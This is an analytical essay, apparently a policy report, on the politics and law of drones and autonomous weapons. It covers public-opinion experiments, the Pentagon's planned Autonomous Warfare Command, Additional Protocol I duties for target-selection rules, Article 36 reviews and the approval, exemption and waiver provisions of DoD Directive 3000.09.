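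A leader may sometimes want to put a crew at risk, because sending an expendable machine does little to show an enemy or an ally how much the leader is prepared to lose. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes another of Lin-Greenberg's exercises, in which players could send a B-2 bomber or a similar unmanned aircraft. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed that the United States had "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both.

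Autonomy may shift political risk again. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a drone mistakenly killed civilians, respondents blamed its operator less if the drone was more autonomous. The study measured blame for the operator, so it doesn't show whether the public would blame the commander or president instead. If the public didn't, leaders would have one less reason to be careful with broad target-selection rules.

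### Do unmanned forces make force too easy to use?

Insurers call the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses "moral hazard." The scholars Sarah Kreps and John Kaag apply the term to drones, arguing that a country whose own people are safe will fight more often and more recklessly, and that foreigners will suffer for it. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) tests part of this argument.

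One experiment analysed 1,147 responses from participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a news story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half of them also read that alternatives to American intervention, such as airlifting in more Iraqi soldiers, were likely to work, while the other half read that they were unlikely to work. If drones created a moral hazard, people who read about a drone strike should have cared little about the alternatives.

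Support for all three kinds of attack fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when there were good alternatives, and the drop for drones was similar to that for ground troops. This is good evidence that Americans still care whether an attack is necessary when drones carry it out. The respondents were Mechanical Turk users, who tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public, but that would matter less for a comparison between randomly assigned groups than for an estimate of overall support.

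Another of their experiments, on a representative sample, supports a weaker version of the worry. Drone strikes won more support than attacks by ground troops but no more than strikes by crewed aircraft. The advantage over ground troops was moderate, about as large as the effect of a higher chance of success. In a 2016 paper for CNAS, Schneider and Macdonald had warned that polls about drones alone might be measuring support for air strikes of any kind.

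In a further experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, people who had been led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret and less satisfaction when civilians died than people who had expected more, although the outcomes were identical. Leaders who advertise a weapon's precision may therefore face more public disapproval for its mistakes, provided the public hears about them. Information about the risks of targeting also affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to an experiment summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

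But voters don't order strikes, and officials may compare sending a drone with doing nothing instead of with sending a crew. Schulman (CNAS, 2018), who spent time around such decisions, recalls that drones offered options where there had been none, or none as simple. In the invented example, at a 25% risk, a crewed mission is worth flying only against targets worth more than about 94 units, while the unmanned aircraft is worth sending against anything above 30. The drone therefore spares a crew when the target is worth between 94 and 200, but not when it is worth between 30 and 94, because no crew would have been sent.

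Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones lead to more uses of force but argues that they keep the resulting clashes smaller. In an MIT News interview about his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, he said that leaders are becoming willing to use force in more situations, though the confrontations do not necessarily escalate. The Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* quotes him as describing the result as "more but milder conflicts".

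That is an improvement only if total harm falls. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the average harm, total harm would rise by half. According to a critical review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the book never combines the two effects to judge whether overall violence rises or falls, and its systematic cases end in May 2022, before most of the drone war in Ukraine. The book also concentrates on crises between states. The number of non-state groups launching drone attacks each year rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to figures in Lawfare, and cheap drones may make civil wars more likely to begin.

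On this evidence, drones probably do not make the American public careless about war. There is much better evidence that they cause some attacks that would not otherwise happen. Broad target-selection rules add to that concern, because commanders who need neither a crew nor good target data have two fewer practical reasons to wait.

### Where American force plans are heading

The Pentagon now plans for unmanned forces on a much larger scale. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, with a target date of October 1, 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. In a November 30 memo,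 they promised a nominee for commander by January 7, according to Vincent's later article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The command does not exist yet. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, and a Senate defence bill proposes something similar. The Army is already acting on the plan. An October memo directs it to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles, and of units that combine crewed and unmanned equipment, by the 2028 fiscal year.

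The Air Force also plans to combine crewed and unmanned aircraft. It is developing unmanned escorts for crewed fighters, and two prototypes first flew in 2025. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of about 1,000 escorts, two for each of 500 fighters. The escorts can fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace while a pilot nearby directs them. A short radio link is harder to jam than a link to a distant base, so keeping the pilot nearby could preserve some human judgement during the attack and reduce the pressure for a broad rule. If the link still fails, the escorts will have only the instructions they already carry.

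These plans show what officials intend, which may differ from what works best. Schneider, discussing her later research at the Hoover Institution, argued that beliefs and identities shape which unmanned weapons the United States buys, and that the process is not strictly rational. In an October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. They also want commanders in each region to choose their own mix, since the Pacific and Europe may need different weapons.

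The choice depends largely on how commanders measure performance. The new command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which usually means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. That measure favours cheap munitions and omits civilian harm, as the commander in the example did. Combat records may not show that harm either. When two munitions without communications links fail to return, the headquarters that launched them may record the same result for both, even if one hit a tractor and the other ran out of fuel over an empty field.

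## What does the law of war demand of the person who sets the rule?

A commander who launches a munition that nobody can call back has the same legal duties as one who sends a pilot, but must meet most of them without knowing which object the munition will hit. The main duties are in Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, and Article 57 places several of them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Britain's military manual, which Sari cites, applies that phrase to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire alone. The duties therefore bind the planner who sets the search area as well as the commander who approves it. It is less clear that they bind the engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier, when nobody was planning an attack.

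### The articles, provision by provision

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not. But many of its rules still bind those states as custom, which is law that arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The jurist Pocar points out that the Protocol's preamble refers to both reaffirming and developing the law, so lawyers have to work out which provisions restated custom and which were new. The usual guide is a 2005 ICRC study, and the last column below gives its rule numbers. The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

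| Provision | Duty | What it requires when nobody knows which object the weapon will hit | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51(2), 52(1) | Do not attack civilians or civilian objects | A profile that civilians and their property are unlikely to match in that area | Rules 1, 7 |
| 51(4) | Direct each attack at a specific military objective, with a weapon whose effects the attacker can limit | Knowledge of every kind of object that could trigger a strike there | Rules 11, 12 |
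| 51(5)(a) | Do not bombard separate objectives in a populated area as if they were one | A reason for each strike other than "it was in the box" | Rule 13 |
| 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | A judgement about every place where the weapon might strike | Rules 14, 18 |
| 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute to military action and whose loss offers a definite advantage at the time | A rule that expires when the advantage does | Rule 8 |
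| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or similar object is not in military use | A weapon that holds fire on doubtful matches | Rule 10 |
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Attention to the area after launch, as far as feasible | Rule 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Disputed (see below) | Rule 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | A narrower rule, or a weapon an operator can recall, where feasible | Rule 17 |
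| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Some way to learn of the problem and stop the weapon | Rule 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it | A warning that covers the whole area | Rule 20 |
| 57(3) | Between targets of similar value, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Limits that steer the weapon away from riskier targets, since it may simply attack its first match | Rule 21 |

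The presumption in cases of doubt is the least settled of these rules in customary law. The Pentagon's law of war manual denied in 2015 that such a presumption existed, and adopted one only in its 2023 revision.

The duty to cancel an attack applies when a problem "becomes apparent". Read literally, this would let a commander avoid the duty by choosing a munition without a communications link, because no one could then learn of a problem. The ICRC's answer is that the commander may have had to use a different weapon if a feasible one would have let a person step in and reduce the harm, and a self-destruct device does not by itself satisfy the duty.

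### Who verifies the target?

Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object a weapon is about to hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. When people choose a named target, they can complete all four before launch.

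People complete only the legal task before the Harpy is launched. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signals and set the required certainty. After launch, the munition gathers emissions, compares them with the library and selects one emitter. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari considers the weapon's share of the work modest, because the emission it detects is also what defines the target category, and it strikes as soon as it confirms a match.

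Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. In normal use, an operator assigns each bomb a target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks the selected target until impact. This version relies on learned features that only tend to accompany a lawful target, and it must not lose the object between detection and strike. If it also adjusted its own target profile, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

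Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, but the law does not require them to succeed. Negotiators in the 1970s rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones such as the danger to scouts and a shortage of reconnaissance aircraft. Sari concludes that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part. But if a human check would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, the weapon could lawfully perform all four tasks, provided it is reliable enough and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

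National manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain's gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", Norway's test is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. The American manual requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari would set no fixed threshold, because the certainty needed should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

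On this view, whether a sensor match counts as verification depends on the area. In the earlier arithmetic, a match was right 98% of the time in the quiet area but only 31% in the busy one, which fails even Norway's test. The stricter setting raised the busy area's figure to 75%, which passes Norway's test but probably not France's.

The ICRC rejects this division of labour. It accepts that machines may do technical tasks but insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, so it wants users to assess every possible strike before activation. Sari replies that a person cannot classify an object that nobody has yet found. If the law reserved every legal determination to humans, no autonomous weapon could ever comply, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari adds that the ICRC also wants information gathered during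 an attack as far as feasible. If the attack starts at activation, that information must be gathered afterwards, and a weapon that selects its own targets gathers it itself.

Sari's objection is strong for a busy coast but weaker where people know the area well. If a commander has good grounds to believe that every emitter of a certain model in the search area is an active enemy radar, those grounds apply to whichever one the munition hits. The CAPTOR minefields worked like this, since friendly submarines stayed away and nothing civilian was at that depth. The less people know about the area, the more the legal result depends on the munition's match. The ICRC's demand for tight limits on place and time therefore makes sense even if Sari is right that a machine may do part of the verifying.

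The United States holds that existing law suffices if armed forces apply it properly. SIPRI (2021), a report by the Stockholm institute, places the country among those that treat the matter as largely a technical question of how far people can express a legal test in terms a sensor can measure in a given setting. A 2019 American paper quoted by SIPRI said that the legal requirements concern attacks, not the firing or activation of a weapon as such. This is closer to Sari's view of timing than to the ICRC's. But it relieves a commander of very few duties, because article 57 binds people who plan an attack, and planning comes before it, however one defines its start.

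### One attack or six?

Suppose a reusable drone patrols the coast for two hours and destroys six radars with six missiles. Five of the radars stood in empty fields. The sixth stood beside a house, and the strike on it killed ten people, as staff had expected. If the patrol counts as one attack, the commander may weigh the ten deaths against the advantage of opening an air corridor. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander must weigh the deaths against the advantage of destroying one more radar after five are gone, and the deaths are much more likely to be excessive.

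The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify when one starts or stops. SIPRI describes two ways to fix the start. An attack could start when the weapon directly endangers someone, which could be at activation, detection or final selection. It could also start with the act that sets events in motion, as in the 1996 international rules on landmines, which regulate the placing of a mine. An attack might end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching. If an operator changes the target profile halfway through the patrol, a new attack may have begun, which would presumably need a new legal assessment.

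The ICRC counts six attacks, all of which began at activation. But it allows the commander to consider the advantage of a larger operation when the strikes form a concerted plan with definite limits, such as when munitions destroy radars as part of an assault on a whole air-defence system. The United States and ten other countries, including Britain, France and Germany, also assess the military advantage of the attack as a whole.

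This compromise is sensible if planners apply it strictly. Each strike needs its own verification and its own estimate of civilian harm, and planners should count a shared advantage toward a strike only to the extent that the strikes depend on each other. If destroying any five of the radars would open the corridor, planners cannot use the corridor's value to justify a sixth strike. The duty to minimise harm leads more directly to the same conclusion, because the commander could have excluded the radar beside the house and still opened the corridor.

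### When is an area a single objective?

Land can be a military objective because of its location, but article 51(5)(a) limits this. It forbids bombarding several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The drafters had in mind the area bombing of cities, in which bombers hit the factories and everything between them.

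The article sets no minimum distance between objectives, but the American delegation at the drafting conference said that they must be at least far enough apart for an attacker to strike them separately. By that test, two launchers on neighbouring streets might have counted as one target for a bomber fleet in 1944, but an attacker whose munition can hit either one alone has little reason to treat them as one.

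SIPRI asks whether the article prohibits an autonomous weapon from attacking several distinct targets on one mission without new authorisation. The better reading is that it does not. A munition that strikes three launchers in a town individually, and nothing between them, has not bombarded the town. The article does prohibit planners from treating the whole town as the target, and so anything the weapon finds there as a lawful target. The article does not apply outside populated areas, but each attack there must still have a specific military objective.

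According to SIPRI, some states presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected similar reasoning in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Sari recounts that the appeals judges held in 2009 that the character of a zone could not make attacks in it lawful, and that the distinction between civilian and military must be drawn case by case. A target-selection rule can therefore use a zone's boundary only as evidence of whether the people and objects inside are legitimate targets.

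### Judging proportionality before launch

The proportionality test weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on which object the weapon hits. Sari therefore argues that the test applies only once the weapon has selected a target, and sees three ways to comply after that. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which lawyers widely agree is beyond present systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which rules out many useful attacks.

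None of these helps much with a munition that only detects radio emissions and has no link to an operator. It could not detect a house beside the radar, so it could not break off the attack to spare it. Whatever the correct legal theory, the only judgement anyone will make about such a weapon's strike comes before launch. The practical test here is the ICRC's, under which every strike that the rule permits must be proportionate.

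A low average number of expected deaths is not enough to make a rule acceptable. If a radar might be at any of 50 sites, and a strike would harm nobody at 49 of them but kill 30 people at the last, the average is 0.6 deaths per strike when all the sites are equally likely. But the planner knows which site is dangerous and can remove it from the rule with almost no loss of military advantage, so the duty to take feasible precautions requires removing it. The invented rule card excludes the hospital, airport and refugee camp for the same reason. If each is treated as a point, three circles with a radius of 1 kilometre take up about 9 of the box's 96 square kilometres.

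The judgement is valid only while the facts it relied on remain true, and some facts change sooner than others. A survey from 13:00 is still good evidence at 16:00 of where the hospital is, but poor evidence of who is on the coast road. The military advantage can also disappear if the aircraft have already passed through the corridor. SIPRI reports that the prevailing view among states is that the assessment must be made closer to the strike when the area is more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. A planner should therefore set the time window by whichever important fact will change first.

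This also helps settle the case of the mobile clinic that parked beside a radar at 15:10. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If staff knew that clinics travelled along that coast, the commander should have allowed for one, perhaps by shortening the window or requiring an operator to approve each strike. If they had no reason to expect a clinic, the launch may have been lawful even though the strike was a disaster. An operator who learned of the clinic in time would have had to stop the munition.

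### Weapons aimed at people

A radar remains a military object even when switched off, but a person's legal protection can change within seconds. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

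The ICRC argues that no general profile can capture these distinctions. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others regard it only as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the motive is to help the enemy but not if it is to sell them, and the two thefts look identical. The ICRC adds that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might violate the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors. For these reasons, it wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

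Supporters of such weapons reply that soldiers also misread these situations, especially when frightened. Russia has argued that machines would remove errors caused by an operator's mental state. According to SIPRI, several states hold that a weapon could act alone if its users could predict that it would reliably tell, in the setting where they would use it, an active combatant from someone who has surrendered or been disabled. Sari also treats the problem as one of performance, and argues that a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is below a set level gives effect to the presumption in cases of doubt.

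That last argument is right about the form of the rule but does not solve the problem. The confidence score measures how closely an image fits a profile, while the legal doubt concerns a person's status. A score of 99% for the presence of a rifle does not establish that the man holding it is a combatant. Article 41 also covers a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a commander could hardly avoid the duty by choosing a sensor that cannot recognise such people.

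Some settings avoid most of these difficulties. The crew of a fighter jet in combat or of a submerged submarine rarely has a chance to surrender, and bystanders are seldom mistaken for either. But these cases do little to support a weapon that looks for human beings, because the target profile describes the machine and not the people inside it. A closed military zone seems a better example, since civilians have no business there, but a person who enters one may still be trying to surrender. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom to defect while his own side shot at him. A weapon set to attack anyone who crossed would have killed him.

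For now, a rule that targets people by profile is very hard to reconcile with the law wherever civilians, wounded fighters or people trying to surrender could realistically be present, as they could in nearly all fighting on land. Better sensors could reduce the problem, but nobody has yet published evidence that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender in combat.

### The law applied to the five steps

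The table gives the likely result for rules aimed at objects. At every step, the expected civilian harm must also not be excessive.

| Step | Likely legal position | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | Plainly lawful if people verified the target | Whether the intelligence is still current |
| Selected group | Plainly lawful if the whole group is military | Whether civilians or their vehicles are mixed in with it |
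| Class in a small area | Usually lawful against missiles, warships or military radars | Whether people know what else there could match |
| Class in a large area | Depends on the setting: defensible in deep water, doubtful over farmland, unlawful over a town that nobody has checked | Whether people can assess every likely kind of strike |
| Everything in an area | Unlawful unless the area holds only military objectives | Whether people can keep civilians out for as long as the weapon is active |

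The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers. The attack is indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, or does not know what else could trigger it. Deveraux's three-vehicle rule for supply routes would fail that test on a road that civilians also use.

International rules allow anti-vehicle minefields subject to precautions, so even the broadest step has lawful uses. The coastal rule card belongs at the third step and is probably lawful, provided the survey was thorough and civilian transmitters do not resemble the radar. Without the drone crew's survey, the same card and munition would belong at the fourth step, and the commander would have no sound basis for judging what a strike might do.

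## Which reviews must the weapon and its rule pass before use?

The commander who fills in the rule card for the coastal munition has to trust that its seeker can tell one radar from another and that the munition will stay inside its assigned area. Nobody can check either on the morning of the launch, so the commander relies on tests and legal reviews that other people carried out before the weapon entered service. Those people had to guess what rules its users would later set.

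### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new methods of warfare, so a new way of using an old weapon can need a review. It applies to buyers as well as makers, so a member state acquiring the Harpy must do its own review, whatever Israel concluded.

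The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews sets out the usual questions. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary law bans the weapon, as with blinding lasers. If not, they ask whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering or severe, widespread and lasting damage to the environment. They also ask whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. Under the guide, reviewers also consider the "dictates of public conscience", an old treaty phrase whose legal force lawyers dispute.

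For a shell or a bullet, engineers can answer most of this on a test range. The coastal munition is harder to judge because whether it is indiscriminate depends on its settings and surroundings, as the earlier arithmetic showed. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, states should judge a weapon by its normal use, not by every possible misuse. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon therefore need to know how broad a rule its users intend to set.

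A useful review would set conditions for use, such as the largest search area, the longest time window and the kinds of terrain that the evidence supports. Planners could treat these as outer limits on the rule card. A commander learns very little from a bare finding that the munition has lawful uses, because nearly every weapon has some.

Reviewers have traditionally left proportionality and precautions to the commander, since both depend on the particular attack. That division works less well when the weapon does part of the work of verifying targets. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, has argued that reviewers should test each function the weapon performs in place of people against the legal rule that governs it. This seems right, because nobody else will be able to check how well the weapon performs those functions after launch.

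More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but most published estimates put the number known to have a standing review procedure at around twenty. The true number may be higher, since states do not have to announce that they have one. They do not have to publish their findings either, and rarely do. A review describes what a weapon can and cannot do, which would be useful to an enemy, and it may contain the manufacturer's trade secrets. No outside body checks the reviews, so two states could examine the same munition and reach opposite conclusions without anyone noticing.

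The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I existed. Because it never joined the Protocol, its reviews rest on Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite without approval from Congress or any other country. That policy is still more detailed than anything most members have published.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review whenever the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It also sets standards for design and testing, the best known of which is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

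The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch objects that this leaves unclear how much judgement is enough and who decides. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles in seconds and a munition that searches a coast for hours need different kinds of supervision. But this flexibility means that the standard depends in practice on individual decisions, which the Pentagon keeps secret.

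The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. The 2012 version limited only time, according to Scharre (2023) in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both. But the commander's intentions determine those limits, and the directive sets no maximum. A commander who intends a nine-hour search of 10,000 square kilometres complies just as well as one who intends a two-hour search of 96. The requirement keeps a weapon within its rule but does little to stop people from writing a very broad one.

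Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon. The directive says tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, whereas its 2012 version said "ensure". Human Rights Watch considers the new wording weaker. It is also more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a place the testers never saw. The more serious problem is that the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds.

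An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption also needs senior review at two points. Three officials must approve it each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
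| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intentions | No separate item, but general policy still requires testing to support it |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item, but tests must reflect the consequences of a mistaken attack |
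| Testing | A plan exists | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |
| Later changes | No separate item | A monitoring system is in place |

Scharre welcomes the item on non-targets as an important addition. It would be stronger if it appeared in both columns, because officials see only a design and a plan at the first review, while at the second they could compare the planned search areas with the errors testers found.

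### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though all still need testing and legal review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption covers the ordinary use of the Phalanx gun. The third is supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels, and the fourth is non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force.

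Scharre notes that the exemption for protecting unmanned vessels, unlike the one for crewed platforms, does not require the weapon to be for local defence against urgent or massed attacks. A supervised weapon on an unmanned patrol boat could therefore qualify for the exemption with a broader target-selection rule than the same weapon on a destroyer.

The directive does not cover mines, though other American policies and treaties restrict them. A minefield that detonates under any vehicle therefore needs no approval under the directive, even though it uses the broadest rule on the five-step scale. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which appears to leave out decision-support software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued in 2026 that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. After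 the Minab strike, there is a good case for examining such software at least as carefully as the missile it directs, whether or not officials call it a weapon.

The coastal munition fits none of the exemptions because it hunts radars on enemy territory and may lose contact with its operator. It would need both senior reviews unless the deputy secretary of defense waived them. Any one of four senior officials may request a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". Scharre calls this an escape clause and notes that the 2012 version appeared to require the officials to ask jointly.

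The waiver removes only the senior approvals. Other parts of the directive still require testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgement. But the directive does not define urgency, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to disclose it. Drafters in Congress have written a notification requirement, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. An expiry date would be a simple improvement, because the urgent need may pass while the waiver is still in force.

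### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not forbid any type of weapon. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, traces the belief that it does to both critics and insiders. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders treated the extra review as a barrier that in effect stopped development. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials may even approve a weapon that targets people.

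Horowitz pointed out that the directive does not require a human in the loop either, because people can exercise their judgement before launch. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and it is not in the 2023 text. The confusion persists inside the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But according to NDTV, the targeting doctrine approved that April raises the possibility that the United States will have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

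Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed one so far. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped answering the question. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes one expert at the department as saying that the process had started but the details were classified. The Pentagon has good reasons to conceal a weapon's range or sensor, but it is harder to see why it could not publish how many weapons its officials had approved, rejected or exempted each year.

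### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* was still discussing what an update should contain, and no updated text had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine.

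The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say whether its limits on time and area will survive. The memorandum does not mention search areas, time windows or classes of target. It requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy criticizes "undue bureaucracy" but also requires rigorous testing.

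One part of that policy may be stricter than the directive. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, an AI-guided munition with no communications link would fail this test after launch, because nobody could monitor or correct it. The drafters probably did not intend to exclude such weapons, and the Pentagon could cite "as needed" to argue that a self-destruct timer is enough. The updated directive would have to settle whether these weapons meet the requirement.

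Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, asking what would reduce the danger if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the senator's warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about malfunctions, but it is less reassuring about broad rules, because a reliable munition could still follow a rule as loose as Deveraux's three-vehicle one.

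### When does a changed rule need a new review?

Suppose senior officials have approved the coastal munition to find and attack one model of radar. Its users now want it to attack tracked vehicles as well, then to search ten times the area, and later to use a retrained version of its image classifier.

The 2023 directive requires a weapon to pass both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and so fall outside the approval. For reviews under international law, the ICRC's 2006 guide recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one. Article 36 does not define when a modified weapon counts as a new one.

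| Change | New senior review? | New testing? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tracked vehicles | Yes, if the approval covered only radars | Yes | Yes |
| Ten times the search area | Not for size alone | If the new surroundings require it | Unclear |
| A retrained classifier | Only if the algorithms differ substantially | Yes | Probably, as a modification |

Adding tracked vehicles is the clearest case for a new review. Vehicles do not reliably emit a recognisable radio signal, so the munition would need a camera and a classifier. Both its target set and its algorithms would then differ from what the officials approved. If they had already approved a library that included tracked vehicles, a planner who selected that entry for the first time would be using the weapon as approved, so no new review would follow, even if nobody had ever used the entry in combat.

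The larger area is the most troubling case, because the directive does not list size among the changes that trigger review. If the area grows from 96 to 960 square kilometres of similar empty coast, officials could reasonably say that the operating environment is the same, though they should not say so if it now includes a market town. A planner could make a tenfold extension by typing new coordinates, and in the earlier calculation for the quiet area, an extension of that size with the same mix of objects raised the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.2 to 2.

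Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so whether they need permission to search a larger area depends largely on what the reviewers wrote. If the reviewers approved searches of up to 200 square kilometres, a larger search would need their permission, but if they approved "coastal operations", it probably would not. Writing a maximum area into every approval would remove most of the doubt without requiring a new review for each mission.

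Searching a larger area might count as a new method of warfare under Article 36, but states usually treat the size of a search as the commander's decision. That is sensible for small adjustments, but less so for a change that moves a munition from a surveyed coast to ground nobody has examined, which could make its use unlawful.

When engineers retrain a classifier on new pictures, they may keep the same program and change only its internal numbers. The directive does not establish whether the result is a different algorithm. It does require later changes to be tested, under the direction of the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, to confirm that they have not damaged critical safety features.

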